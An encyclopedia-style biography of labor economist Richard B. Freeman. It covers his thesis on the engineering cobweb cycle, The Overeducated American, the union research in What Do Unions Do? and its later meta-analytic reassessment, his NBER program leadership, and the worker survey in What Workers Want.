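# Richard B. Freeman: a labor economist's career, from the college job market and unions to the ownership of robots

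## Who is Richard Freeman, and how did he become a labor economist?

Richard B. Freeman (born 1943) is an American economist and the Herbert Ascherman Professor of Economics at Harvard University. His field is labor economics, the study of what determines wages, jobs, training and working conditions. He is best known for *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), which he wrote with James Medoff, and more recently for arguing that who owns the robots determines who gains from them. Earlier, he spent about ten years studying the job market for college graduates. In *Richard Freeman, Distinguished Fellow 2016*, the American Economic Association credited him with pioneering work on virtually every part of the field. It attributed his influence largely to the subjects he studied, and also to methods that are "spare" but draw on many kinds of data.

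### From Newburgh to Chicago and back to Harvard

Freeman described his early years in a December 2022 interview with the Princeton economist Orley Ashenfelter for *The Work Goes On* (2023), the university's oral history of labor economists. He started school in Newburgh, New York, where his family lived on a chicken farm, then moved to Queens and later to Oradell, a well-off New Jersey suburb. The high school principal in New Jersey read his New York record, took him for a troublemaker and put him in a slower class. Freeman became friends with his classmates there, and he thinks the year taught him to pay attention to "fairly normal people" and not only to the smart and the rich.

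At Dartmouth College, Freeman knew mainly that he did not want to be an engineer, although his father and, it seemed to him, the US government wanted him to become one. For a while he took only mathematics. Then he met Martin Segal, a labor economist who had fled the Nazis in Poland and served in the US Army. Segal became probably his best friend at college. Segal would ask why a person was doing something before writing down a model of it. Freeman accepted the usual framework, in which people weigh marginal benefits against marginal costs, but Segal convinced him that an economist also has to know "what's going on in people's heads".

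Segal had studied at Harvard under John Dunlop, who knew union and business leaders, helped negotiate their agreements, and later became US Secretary of Labor. Freeman also went to Harvard, where he wanted to do mathematical economics. He found Dunlop forbidding and avoided his course. A class with Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in measuring national income, convinced him that there was not much point in writing models without evidence for them. In his second year, he took Dunlop's course on Segal's advice, and Dunlop became his supervisor. Freeman was not yet interested in Dunlop's subject, industrial relations, which is the study of bargaining between unions and employers. He wanted to work on human capital, meaning education seen as an investment that people make to raise their later pay.

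Freeman (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates his BA to 1964 and his PhD to 1969. The reference entry *Freeman, Richard B. 1944–* puts both degrees a year earlier and his birth a year later. It lists his posts as Yale in 1968–69, Harvard in 1969–70, Chicago from 1970 to 1972, then Harvard again, as associate professor from 1973 and full professor from 1976. But in January 1972 Segal described his former student as an assistant professor at Harvard and Chicago at the same time, a status he called "highly irregular".

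Freeman says he loved everybody at Chicago, with one reservation. In Milton Friedman's seminar, he had been asking questions about how people actually decide, which economists would now call behavioral. Friedman took him aside and said he didn't want Freeman there if he was going to raise them. Friedman said economists had only their own tools and would go blind if they looked outside them. Freeman says he took no offense. He went instead to the seminar of Gary Becker, who had done much to build human capital theory and never told him a question was out of bounds. Gregg Lewis, another Chicago labor economist, was "a sort of father figure". Economists at Chicago took rational choice very seriously, and the main result of the thesis Freeman had already finished at Harvard fit poorly with that view.

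### The thesis: engineers and the cobweb

The thesis grew out of the advice he had turned down. He wanted to know what leads people to choose engineering, or not to, when the country is begging for engineers. He published a revised version in 1971 as *The Market for College-Trained Manpower*. Segal (1972), reviewing it for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, praised it highly but warned that even a sophisticated lay reader would find it "rather heavy going". Its central answer, in Segal's summary, was that young men entered highly trained occupations in response to economic incentives. Higher pay drew students into a field, and the extra specialists appeared several years later, after their training. Pay also affected students already enrolled, more of whom finished their training when salaries in the occupation rose quickly.

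The elasticity of supply measures this response. Freeman (1982), in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply*, defined it for education as the percentage change in the number of people choosing a field for each 1 percent change in the reward. With an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent rise in pay brings in 20 percent more students. The elasticity depends on how many people are "on the margin" between careers. These are mostly young people, since older workers have already put years into their occupations. Freeman estimated an elasticity of 1.82 within a year and 3.25 over the long run for bachelor's-level engineers, and 0.95 and 2.79 for law.

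A large elasticity combined with a long training period can make a market swing. This is the cobweb model, in which people choose a field by today's pay but enter it years later. The numbers below are purely illustrative. Let G be the number of new engineers in a cohort, in thousands, and W their starting pay, in thousands of dollars. Employers will pay

W = 120 − 2G,

so a bigger cohort earns less. Students look at current pay when they enroll, and the next cohort to graduate is

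G = 0.4W − 12.

Supply and demand balance at G = 20 and W = 80. At that pay, 20,000 students enroll and employers will hire 20,000 graduates.

Demand now rises to W = 138 − 2G. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) gives the founding of NASA in 1958 as its example of such a shock. Training an engineer takes years, so employers compete for the same 20,000 graduates and pay jumps to 98. Employers complain of a shortage. Students see the higher pay and enroll in large numbers, and about four years later 27,200 of them graduate. Employers will hire that many only if pay falls to 83.6, and people start to talk of a glut. Enrollment then drops, so later graduating classes are smaller and pay rises again.

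| Cohort | Graduates (thousands) | Starting pay ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Before demand rises | 20 | 80 |
| When demand rises | 20 | 98 |
| Second | 27.2 | 83.6 |
| Third | 21.4 | 95.1 |
| Fourth | 26.0 | 85.9 |
| Eventual resting point | 24 | 90 |

Each cohort misses the resting point by 80 percent as much as the one before it, on the opposite side, because the product of the two slopes, 2 and 0.4, is 0.8. If that product were above 1, the swings would grow instead of shrinking. The elasticity in the example is also not far from Freeman's. Pay rises by 22.5 percent, from 80 to 98, and the next cohort is 36 percent larger, which gives an elasticity of 1.6.

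The overshoot happens because students use today's pay to predict pay four years from now. If they understood the market and knew that everyone else was also reading about the shortage, they would expect pay of 90, not 98. Only 24,000 would then enroll, and the market would settle in a single cohort. If they expected 94, halfway between the two, the next cohort would be 25,600 and pay would fall to 86.8, so the first overshoot would be half as large. According to the National Academy of Engineering, immigration also steadies the market, because firms can hire engineers from abroad within about a year.

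Freeman's own model was richer than this. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, a master's thesis that re-estimated it, sets out the 1976 version:

- First-year engineering enrollment rises with engineers' starting pay, falls with pay in other professions, and carries over in part from the year before.
- Starting pay falls with the number of new engineering graduates. It rises with national spending on research and development (R&D) and with the output of durable goods.

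Substituting the second relation into the first links a large graduating class to a small entering one, which is the cobweb. Freeman's original equations covered 1948 to 1967 and explained about 90 percent of the variation in enrollment and pay. Syverson had trouble reproducing them. His equations fit less closely and few of their coefficients were statistically significant, which he suspected was due to patchy data from just after the war. He reproduced the 1976 version, which ran to 1972, almost exactly, and it still fit when he extended it to 1984. The number of college freshmen explained almost nothing more once the economic variables were included. In the early 1970s, engineering enrollment fell while the number of 18-year-old men was growing.

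Recalling the swings in the interview, Freeman said that "you can just see these curves in the data", and that the pattern did not fit rational expectations, in which people use all the information they have and make no systematic mistakes. He was more restrained in his 1982 survey, where he called the engineering cycle "stable and dampened" and wrote that supply badly overshoots only after a considerable shock.

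Later economists agreed that students respond to pay but doubted that they are shortsighted. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found enrollment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, but a model in which students partly forecast future demand fitted the US data reasonably well. They had tested expectations based on past pay, future pay, both, and current pay alone. According to a National Academies summary, their work implies that supply should be less volatile than a simple cobweb model suggests. The two models are hard to tell apart by fit alone. In *Cobweb versus rational expectations models*, a study of occupational choice, the cobweb model fitted almost as well as the rational expectations model, but the two behaved very differently in simulation.

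Demand for engineers also rose and fell. R&D spending climbed through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, and had fallen by the early 1970s. In Syverson's data for 1948 to 1972, it alone accounted for 94 percent of the variation in engineers' starting pay. Enrollment that rises and falls with research budgets looks much like a cobweb, even if students are not especially shortsighted. Not every profession follows the same pattern. Syverson cites work by Peter Pashigian on lawyers, whose numbers adjusted too slowly to oscillate. Kuehn and Salzman explain that engineering is more likely to oscillate because its curriculum is long and prescribed and firms cannot easily find substitutes for engineers' skills.

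The model did best as a forecasting tool. In a 1975 paper, Freeman applied the same idea, that students respond to pay, to physics doctorates. Freeman (1981), in *Implications of the Changing U.S. Labor Market for Higher Education*, compared the results with forecasts that extended past trends. For 1979–80, his model predicted 786 new physics PhDs, while the trend forecasts ranged from 2,492 to 3,350. The actual number was 885, or 843 after adjusting for the growing share of foreign students. This result is striking whether students were naive about the future or only disliked a bad job market when they saw one.

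Freeman still sees the cycle at work. In 2022 he told Ashenfelter that a boom in computer science had drawn in students, and that the market was now falling because there were too many of them.

### *The Overeducated American*

In *The Overeducated American* (1976), Freeman extended the argument from single professions to college as a whole. The supply of graduates had kept growing after demand slowed. He argued that the payoff to a degree had fallen so far since about 1970 that more investment in college would be marginally worthwhile at best, probably for many years.

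The 1981 paper restates and updates the evidence. Among men aged 25 to 34 who worked full-time, year-round, college graduates earned 1.39 times as much as high school graduates in 1969 and 1.16 times as much in 1974. Freeman put the return on investing in four years of college at perhaps 11 percent before the fall and 7 percent after it. The number of graduates in professional work grew by 73 for every 100 graduates added to the labor force between 1962 and 1968, but by only 46 between 1969 and 1976. Young men responded by enrolling less. The share of men aged 18 and 19 in college fell from 44 percent in 1969 to 33.4 percent five years later, while women's enrollment held roughly steady. Colleges that had been turning applicants away began recruiting them. The University of California at Riverside mailed 12,000 packs of outsize playing cards with facts about the campus printed on the back.

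The slump was uneven across fields, which isn't clear from the book's title. A new engineer's starting pay was 1.23 times that of a humanities or social science graduate in 1969 and 1.64 times in 1981. In a companion paper, Freeman found that the graduate premium was falling across the developed world, not just in the United States, as universities expanded. He read this as ordinary movement along a demand curve, with relative pay falling as the number of graduates rose.

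The economists James Smith and Finis Welch thought Freeman had mistaken crowding among new workers for a general fall in the value of a degree. The baby boom was entering the labor market, and in *The overeducated American?*, Smith and Welch (1978) saw in the same data "an overcrowded new entrant and not an overeducated American". They argued that if degrees in general had lost value, experienced graduates should also have lost ground relative to other workers, but they had not.

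Freeman's 1981 reply addressed a related question, whether the unlucky entrants would catch up. He cited three studies, one of them his own, in which graduates' earnings had grown more slowly than those of high school graduates. That is fair evidence of lasting damage to one generation. It does not answer the point about older graduates, and Freeman's other work gives that point some support. He found that employers cannot easily substitute men of one age for men of another, so a large increase in the number of young men mainly lowers the pay of young men.

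The premium then rose very sharply between 1979 and 1986, to a level above anything in the earlier data, and critics have held this against the book ever since. But the American Economic Association credits Freeman with foreseeing a correction and a new boom, which it says came "with a vengeance". In his 1981 paper, he did forecast that the market would rebound toward the end of the 1980s, largely because there would be fewer young people and so fewer new graduates.

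This defense is only partly convincing. He had the direction right, and a recovery follows from his model, in which low pay shrinks the next cohorts of graduates. But the rise was well under way before the date he gave. A reader who skipped college because of the book's title would have missed one of the best periods on record for holding a degree. The book is better as an account of a slump than as a judgment on how much education Americans should have.

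### *The Black Elite*

While the job market for graduates in general was weakening, it had been improving fast for Black graduates. *The Black Elite*, also from 1976, was a report for the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education on the job market for highly educated Black Americans. In its forerunner, *Changes in the Labor Market for Black Americans, 1948-72*, Freeman (1973) had found "extraordinary economic advance" relative to whites among Black women and college-trained Black men. But Black and white Americans still differed markedly in employment and unemployment, and the gains after 1964 went disproportionately to the highly educated and to people from better-off homes. In *Black economic progress since 1964*, Freeman (1978) called the advances a major social achievement and credited national anti-discrimination policy, while noting that most groups of Black Americans had not reached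 parity with whites. According to the American Economic Association's citation, the gains "did not continue for long".

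## What did "What Do Unions Do?" argue, and has it held up?

Before 1984, most American economists treated a union as a monopoly that raised the price of its members' labor, leading employers to hire fewer of them. In this view, the workers who lost out looked for nonunion jobs and pushed down pay there. Milton Friedman concluded that unions had made high-paid workers better off at the expense of low-paid ones. Specialists in industrial relations viewed unions more favorably. Slichter, Healy and Livernash had done case studies of more than a hundred unionized firms and found that the challenge from unions generally improved management, but they lacked the kind of statistical evidence that economists had on wages.

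Economists were also losing interest in unions. Freeman and Medoff (1979), in *The Two Faces of Unionism*, reported that the share of articles in major economics journals that were about unions had fallen from 9.2 percent in the 1940s to 0.4 percent in the early 1970s.

### Exit, voice and the two faces

Freeman had avoided studying unions because Dunlop knew the subject much better. Then the American Economic Association asked him for a paper on what *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by his Harvard colleague Albert Hirschman, meant for labor markets. Hirschman argued that dissatisfied people can either leave ("exit") or try to change things by speaking up ("voice"). For example, a diner whose soup is too salty can find another restaurant or tell the chef.

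Hirschman wrote about exit in the abstract. In the Princeton University interview, Freeman recalled thinking, "Oh, this is quit." Unions ought to make people quit less, and he found that nobody had firmly established this. His paper came out in 1976 and attracted James Medoff, who asked to join him. The two could use computer files on thousands of individual workers and firms, which earlier researchers had lacked. Later, an editor at Basic Books suggested a book and taught Freeman to leave the econometrics in the papers. By July 2015, 1,480 works had cited *What Do Unions Do?*, according to *The Economics of Trade Unions* (2017), by Doucouliagos, Freeman and Laroche.

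In *What Do Unions Do?*, Freeman and Medoff argued that unions have two faces. The monopoly face is a union's power to raise its members' pay above the competitive level. The other face is collective voice, meaning that workers change conditions by speaking through a union instead of quitting. They called this face "collective voice/institutional response" because the outcome depends on how management responds to workers' complaints.

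Voice has to be collective for two reasons. First, many working conditions are public goods, which everyone in the workplace shares. Suppose better ventilation costs $5,000 and is worth $100 to each of 100 workers. It is worth twice its cost, but no single worker will campaign for it to gain $100. Second, workers are afraid to complain alone, because an employer can fire a lone complainer, whereas US law protects workers who act together.

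A union also changes which workers' wishes influence a firm. A nonunion firm mainly has to please the marginal worker, who might leave and is usually young and mobile. It can largely ignore older workers who would lose too much by moving. Union leaders need votes from both groups, so they bargain for something closer to what the average worker wants.

### Wages and benefits

The Chicago economist Gregg Lewis had estimated that union workers earned on average 10 to 15 percent more than comparable nonunion workers. Freeman and Medoff accepted that this wage premium was substantial but found that it varied widely. It was larger for younger and less educated workers, and in heavily organized or regulated industries.

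Their more surprising claim was that the premium cost society very little, about 0.3 percent of gross national product or less. A rough calculation shows how this can be. Suppose a 15 percent premium leads union employers to hire 15 percent fewer workers, and that union members' pay makes up a fifth of national output. The displaced workers produce less in their next jobs, by anything from nothing to 15 percent, or half of 15 percent on average. The loss is then

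½ × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.00225,

or a little over 0.2 percent of output. This leaves out strikes and restrictive work rules. Freeman and Medoff put the working time lost directly to strikes at about 0.2 percent a year on average. The union premium has since fallen, which makes the monopoly cost smaller still.

The two economists also found that unions shift pay toward benefits, especially pensions and insurance, which older workers value most. To check whether unions had simply organized firms that were already generous, they compared blue-collar and white-collar workers in the same establishments, and found that this explained little of the difference. In a reassessment also titled *What Do Unions Do?*, Freeman (2005) reported that 83 percent of union workers had pension coverage in 1979, compared with 39 percent of nonunion workers. By 2002 the gap had narrowed but was still large, at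 76 percent against 46 percent. How much unions raise benefits through voice is less certain. The book attributed about half of the extra spending on benefits to voice, while a later estimate by John Budd attributed about a quarter.

### Quits and inequality

Higher pay alone should make workers less likely to quit, so the test of voice is whether union members quit less than nonunion workers on the same pay. In a University of Michigan survey that followed the same people over time, Freeman and Medoff found that, with wages held fixed, unionism reduced quits by about 45 percent and lengthened time with the employer by about 36 percent. In turnover data for manufacturing industries, the reduction in quits was 34 to 48 percent. The effect was larger for older men than for younger ones, as the theory predicts.

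Oddly, union members also said they were less satisfied with their jobs. The book argued that unions stir up discontent to use in bargaining, and that this discontent was not quite "real". Freeman later withdrew that wording, preferring to say that union members judge their jobs by different standards. He also pointed out that anyone who argues that union jobs are simply worse must also explain the low quit rate.

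On inequality, the monopoly view predicts that unions widen the gap between organized workers and everyone else. Freeman and Medoff agreed that this happens, but found two larger effects in the other direction. Unions push for standard rates, so that people doing the same job get the same pay whatever their supervisor thinks of them. They also raise blue-collar pay relative to white-collar pay. The 1979 paper added up the three effects for men in manufacturing, measuring inequality by the variance of the logarithm of earnings:

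0.201 + 0.004 − 0.014 − 0.045 = 0.146

The first figure is inequality without unions. The monopoly effect raises it by 0.004, the narrower gap between white-collar and blue-collar pay lowers it by 0.014, and standard rates lower it by 0.045. Inequality falls by 27 percent, and by 21 percent outside manufacturing. Among private-sector blue-collar workers in a typical industry, Black workers earned about 9 percent less per hour than white workers in the union sector and about 15 percent less in the nonunion sector.

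This finding has held up well. Later research extended it to women and public employees. Freeman also cited evidence from Italy, where pay differences narrowed while a national system of wage adjustment was in force and widened after the country abandoned it.

### How productivity can rise while profits fall

Unions can make a workplace more productive by reducing quits, which means less hiring and training. Senior workers who don't fear competition from juniors may teach them more, and managers who have to pay higher wages look harder for waste. Unions can also lower productivity, through restrictive work rules or by putting seniority ahead of ability.

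To find the net effect, researchers compared output per worker in union and nonunion settings, adjusting for capital per worker and other differences. These were the estimates in the 1979 paper:

| Setting | Effect of unions on output per worker |
|---|---|
| All manufacturing | +20 to +25% |
| Wooden household furniture | +15% |
| Cement | +6 to +8% |
| Underground coal, 1965 | +25 to +30% |
| Underground coal, 1975 | −20 to −25% |

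The cement study is the most convincing of these because Kim Clark could measure output in physical quantities and had data on some plants before and after they unionized. When a union came in, the company usually replaced the plant's managers and ran it more strictly. Coal shows how much a union's effect on productivity depends on its relationship with management. The industry had a union throughout, but a large productivity gain turned into a large loss as the United Mine Workers fell into internal conflict and less experienced supervisors took over.

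Almost no one had studied how unions affect profits when Freeman took up the question. He and Medoff found that unionized employers earned a lower return on capital, mostly in concentrated industries that had been very profitable.

A union can raise a firm's productivity and still lower its profits. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and $10 million of capital, and each worker produces $60,000 a year after materials and earns $40,000. Profit is $2 million, a 20 percent return. A union then raises pay by 15 percent, to $46,000, and productivity rises by 5 percent, to $63,000. Output rises by $300,000 but wages rise by $600,000, so profit falls to $1.7 million, a 17 percent return. Because wages start at two-thirds of output, productivity would have to rise by 10 percent to keep profit from falling.

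The owners in this example would spend up to $300,000 a year to keep the union out, even though the union makes the workplace more productive. In the Princeton University interview, Freeman described the relationship as a game in which the two sides gain by cooperating and then fight over how to divide the gain.

He and Medoff attributed a quarter to a half of the decline in private-sector union membership to this kind of resistance. Several reviewers thought workers had lost interest in unions instead. Freeman replied that companies would not keep paying for anti-union campaigns that did nothing, and that in surveys about a third or more of nonunion workers said they would vote for a union. These are good reasons to think resistance matters, but they don't show how much of the decline it caused.

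The example also shows a tension in the early work. The 1979 paper suggested that the productivity gain in manufacturing might roughly cover the cost of higher wages. If it had, profits would not have fallen, and employers would have had little reason to resist unions. The evidence that profits fell therefore pointed to a productivity effect well below 20 to 25 percent.

Freeman and Medoff still judged unions favorably overall, concluding that the voice face dominated the monopoly face in the United States of their time. They wrote that unions "are associated with greater efficiency in most settings", reduce inequality, and contribute to economic and political freedom.

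### The main objections

#### Selection

Because workers aren't randomly assigned to unions, Freeman and Medoff (1981) asked in *The Impact of Collective Bargaining* whether the differences they were finding were illusions created by poor experiments. Union members might quit less because they are the kind of people who stay in their jobs anyway. Freeman followed the same workers over time and found that the same person was less likely to quit a union job than a nonunion one. The lower quit rate was due largely to unions' effect on workers' behavior, not to unions organizing stable workers.

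This reply makes a strong case about quits but doesn't prove that voice is the cause. Freeman attributed to voice whatever effect remained after he accounted for pay and benefits, and he has acknowledged that researchers lack good measures of voice itself. David Lewin, a scholar of industrial relations, objected that the book emphasized voice and neglected power. Freeman largely accepts that the two go together, since managers too often ignore workers who have a voice but no power.

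Selection is harder to rule out for firms. Unions may organize more productive firms, which would make their effects look better than they are, or workers may turn to unions when a firm is struggling, which would make them look worse. John DiNardo and David Lee (2004) addressed this by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won its election with workplaces where it narrowly lost. Because a few votes decided the result, the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Freeman cites their work as evidence that unions do not make businesses more likely to close. But a union that barely wins may also be weak in bargaining, so the method may miss the effects of unions with more support.

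#### Thin evidence on productivity

The table above rests on four studies, one of them an undergraduate thesis and another a doctoral thesis. In 1986, Barry Hirsch and John Addison called the evidence for a productivity effect "underwhelming". Freeman eventually conceded much of their criticism. The large manufacturing estimate came from comparing industries across states, and he now thinks unionized Minnesota and nonunion Mississippi were probably making goods of different quality. Clark's own later work on a broader set of businesses found an effect of −2 percent.

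#### Investment

If a union takes part of the profit from a new machine, the firm has less reason to buy it. Hirsch found that unionized American firms invested less in equipment and in research and development than similar nonunion firms. Freeman called growth the book's "most egregious" omission. He replies that a nonunion firm may make the investment a union firm passes up, leaving the national total unchanged. He adds that union pensions increase saving, and so the supply of capital, though he admits that nobody has measured whether this makes up for the loss.

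The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, attributes about 55 percent of the fall in the Rust Belt's share of manufacturing employment between 1950 and 2000 to companies cutting investment and jobs in response to union wage pressure. That would be a large loss for the region, but a region's share also falls when production moves elsewhere in the country, so the figure is compatible with Freeman's reply.

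### What hundreds of studies found

Meta-analysis combines the estimates from many studies and adjusts for differences in their methods. Doucouliagos and Laroche (2003), in *What Do Unions Do to Productivity?*, found a positive association between unions and productivity in the United States and in US manufacturing, but a negative one in Britain. A year later, Doucouliagos and Laroche (2004), in *The impact of U.S. unions on productivity*, put the American effect at around 10 percent in manufacturing and 7 percent in education. This was encouraging for the book, although the British result showed that it could not be a general law. Freeman agrees that the title should have been *What Do US Unions Do?*

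He then joined the meta-analysts, and the manufacturing effect disappeared. The 2017 book covered 301 studies. *How Credible Is Trade Union Research?* (2018), by Doucouliagos, Freeman and colleagues, summarized the book's averages for the United States. These averages are partial correlations, not percentage effects. They run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things move together when other factors are held constant.

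| Outcome | Average association with unions, US |
|---|---|
| Productivity, manufacturing | −0.02 |
| Productivity, construction | +0.20 |
| Productivity growth | +0.01 |
| Profits | −0.13 |
| Investment in physical capital | −0.23 |
| Investment in intangible capital | −0.34 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.03 |

Only the figures for construction, profits and the two kinds of investment are statistically significant. The result for productivity growth is more favorable to unions than an earlier one. *Unions and productivity growth* (Doucouliagos and Laroche, 2003) found a negative association, especially in the United States.

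The 2018 paper found little sign that researchers or journals had suppressed inconvenient results. It gives the 1984 book some credit for this, since the two faces allow for an effect in either direction and so left researchers free to publish whatever they found. But most of the studies behind these averages were too small to detect a real effect reliably. The usual standard is at least an 80 percent chance of detecting one, and even on generous assumptions only 7 percent of the estimates for productivity in US manufacturing met it. Few studies dealt seriously with cause and effect either. The share of estimates that tried to ranged from 5 percent, for productivity outside manufacturing, to 24 percent, for intangible investment.

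The effects also vary widely across settings. For manufacturing productivity, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.12 around an average close to zero. If they follow a bell curve, unions raise productivity in roughly four settings out of ten and lower it in the rest. This fits the 1984 book's statement that unionism "per se is neither a plus nor a minus to productivity" better than it fits the book's verdict. The sign of the effect rarely changes across settings only for the two kinds of investment, where the average is large compared with the variation.

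The source of the lost profits is also in doubt. The book placed the losses mainly in concentrated industries, where a union would take a share of monopoly profits with little harm to efficiency. Doucouliagos and Laroche, in *Unions and Profits*, rejected market power as the source. They found some evidence, though not proof, that unions capture quasi-rents, the returns on investments a firm has already made and can't easily undo. This would help explain why unionized firms invest less.

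The book's findings that unions reduce quits, narrow pay differences, increase benefits and lower profits are secure, at least for the United States, and British data also show the effect on quits. It is now also well established that unionized American firms invest less, a finding that was not in the book. Researchers still dispute whether voice is what keeps workers from quitting, whether unions raise productivity on average, and whether the country as a whole invests less because of them. The book's favorable verdict on efficiency depended heavily on the productivity results and has held up worst of its conclusions. The case for unions now rests more on equality, where the evidence is much better.

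## What did he build and lead at the NBER, Harvard and the LSE?

Freeman did much of his union research through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organization whose members mostly work at universities. In 1978 it issued his early papers on unions, benefits and pay differences and started a program in labor economics, which he directed for about three decades.

### Directing Labor Studies

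An NBER program brings together economists who work in the same field. Its director has a say in who joins and whose work gets discussed, but doesn't employ the members and can't tell them what to study. The NBER president appoints junior members on the advice of program directors and steering committees. Directors also organize meetings and report on their field every few years in the NBER's magazine.

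The NBER dates Labor Studies to 1978, when its president, Martin Feldstein, launched five programs at once. But the reference entry *Freeman, Richard B. 1944–* lists Freeman as its director from 1977. Feldstein took office in April 1977 (Feldstein, Meyer and Friedman 1977, *Research Leadership*), so he may have recruited Freeman before the program formally existed.

Freeman stepped down in 2009. NBER (2009) still named him as director of a meeting that April, and in July the schedule for the NBER's *Personnel Economics Workshop* (2009) began with a dinner in his honor. The NBER's *Meetings* (2009) shows that David Card of Berkeley had the job by October. David Autor and Alexandre Mas succeeded Card in 2017, and the NBER now lists Lisa Kahn and Isaac Sorkin as co-directors.

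Under Freeman, the program grew from ten working papers in 1979 to about 60 a year for most of the 1980s and 176 in 2006, more than any other NBER program. "Once upon a time, I read all of the papers," Freeman (2007) wrote in *Program Report*, but by then that was nearly impossible. Specialists from Labor Studies had also started separate programs on education, children and aging. Some of the growth came from having more members, and the program kept growing after he left. Autor and Mas (2021), in *Program Report*, counted nearly 190 members and an average of more than 300 papers a year.

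The program's range of topics also widened. In the 1980s the Australian economist Bob Gregory told Freeman that American labor economists worked on narrower topics than Australian ones. Freeman attributed this to the size of the US market, which let people specialize. By early 2007 the program's papers covered happiness, terrorist organizations and women artists, and five of the 13 papers issued that March used evidence from other countries.

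### Young people, public employees and other countries

Freeman also edited conference volumes, which let him focus a group of researchers on one question. *The Youth Labor Market Problem* (1982), which he edited with David Wise, found that serious joblessness was concentrated among a fairly small share of young Americans. Most others moved between school and jobs without lasting trouble.

Black teenagers and young men in poor city neighborhoods were much more likely to be in the group that struggled, but national surveys reached few of them. Freeman and his colleagues therefore ran their own survey of about 2,400 young Black men in the poorest parts of Boston, Chicago and Philadelphia. In *The Black Youth Employment Crisis* (1986), edited with Harry Holzer, Freeman asked which of these men were escaping poverty. Those who went to church spent more of their time at work or in school and were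 less involved in crime, even after he accounted for family background. He thought churchgoing caused at least part of the difference. That is plausible, but a survey like this can't rule out that steadier young men are also more likely to go to church.

*When Public Sector Workers Unionize* (1988), edited with Casey Ichniowski, covered the public sector, where American unions were still growing. Its contributors found that bargaining spread among police officers, teachers and other public employees after states passed laws requiring governments to negotiate with them. This only partly supports Freeman's view that the law and employers' behavior strongly affect union membership, because states where unions were already popular were also more likely to pass such laws.

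The comparative volumes were about how much a country's labor market depends on its institutions, such as unions, minimum wages and welfare benefits. Freeman directed one of the largest projects with Card and Richard Blundell, on Britain after Margaret Thatcher's reforms, which weakened unions and deregulated markets. The results appeared in *Seeking a Premier Economy* (2004). Freeman (2002) wrote in *Program Report* that the reforms improved employment rates and ended Britain's long slide in national income per head, but also increased inequality. Real wages grew faster than inequality did, so even the lowest-paid workers became better off. For example, if average real pay rises by 30 percent while the pay of the lowest earners falls by 10 percent relative to the average, their own pay still rises by 17 percent, because 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17.

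The British result is hard to reconcile with the view that Freeman is simply an advocate of unions and regulation. It is also hard to attribute to any single reform, because Britain changed its union law, taxes, benefits and state-owned industries within a few years.

Freeman and Daniel Devroye also used an international literacy survey to test whether some countries have more unequal incomes because their people's skills are more unequal, and they rejected this explanation. Freeman concluded from the program's comparative research that economists have to study institutions alongside supply and demand. When IZA, a labor research institute in Bonn, awarded him a prize in 2007, its committee concluded from his comparisons that institutions can greatly change how income is distributed, but that their effects on efficiency are "modest and hard to detect" (IZA 2007). The committee added that a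 policy that works in one country may fail in another with different institutions.

### London, Harvard and the science workforce

The British project was a joint effort with the Institute for Fiscal Studies and the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics (LSE), where Freeman also worked for many years. At different times he was the Centre's co-director, executive director of its Programme in Discontinuous Economics and a senior research fellow. He was also a visiting professor at the LSE from 2006 to 2010. His July 2025 CV lists no current post there.

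At Harvard he has helped lead a labor organization at each of its three stages. It began in 1942 as the Harvard Trade Union Program, which trains union leaders. The Labor and Worklife Program at Harvard Law School grew up around it, adding research and policy work, and later became the Center for Labor and a Just Economy, which still runs the training course. Freeman was faculty co-chair of the Trade Union Program, then faculty co-director of Labor and Worklife, and is now a faculty co-director of the Center.

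His July 2025 CV also lists his current posts as Ascherman professor and co-director of the Harvard Center for Green Buildings and Cities. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Richard B. Freeman* lists both posts and his position as a research associate of the NBER.

Freeman also returned to the subject of his thesis. He directed the NBER's Science and Engineering Workforce Project, supported by the Sloan Foundation, and still listed the post as current in 2018 (Freeman, 2018). The project studied careers in research and engineering, including the growing role of foreign scientists. Its volumes include *Science and Engineering Careers in the United States* (2009), edited with Daniel Goroff, and *U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy* (2018), edited with Hal Salzman.

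In a chapter of the 2009 volume, Freeman, Tanwin Chang and Hanley Chiang applied the thesis's question to the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships. Per new science or engineering graduate, the foundation awarded about a third as many fellowships in the 2000s as from the 1950s to the 1970s. When the fellowships paid more relative to what graduates could earn elsewhere, more students applied. So the government can draw more people into science by paying for their training, and not only by waiting for salaries to rise. Freeman argued for this in a 2006 proposal for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution.

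### The commission and *What Workers Want*

In 1993 the Clinton administration set up the Commission on the Future of Worker-Management Relations to consider how to change American labor law. John Dunlop, Freeman's former supervisor, chaired it, and Freeman was a member.

Under the law, if a majority at a workplace voted for a union, it bargained for everyone there. Otherwise, workers usually had no formal representation. The law also restricted committees in which managers and employees discussed pay and conditions, because employers had once used compliant "company unions" to keep real ones out. The commission recommended faster union elections and somewhat more freedom for employee committees. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, before the final report came out, and Congress did not adopt the report's main proposals.

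Freeman thought the debate was missing evidence from workers themselves. With Joel Rogers, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, he directed the Worker Representation and Participation Survey, which became the book *What Workers Want* (1999). In late 1994, interviewers telephoned about 2,400 people who worked for private employers with at least 25 staff, excluding top managers. They asked how much influence people had at work and how much they wanted, how they would vote in a union election, and what sort of organization they would design.

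| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Do you want more influence at work? | 63% did |
| Would you vote for a union? (nonunion workers) | 32% would |
| Would you vote to keep your union? (union members) | 90% would |
| Who should run an employee organization? | About 85% preferred employees and management jointly |
| Would you rather have a weak organization that management cooperates with, or a stronger one that it opposes? | 63% chose the weak one, 22% the strong one |

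About 11 percent of private-sector workers belonged to a union at the time. If 90 percent of those members and 32 percent of nonmembers supported unions, as in the survey, overall support would have been about 38 percent, more than three times actual membership. Freeman and Rogers called the difference between the representation workers wanted and what they had a "representation gap".

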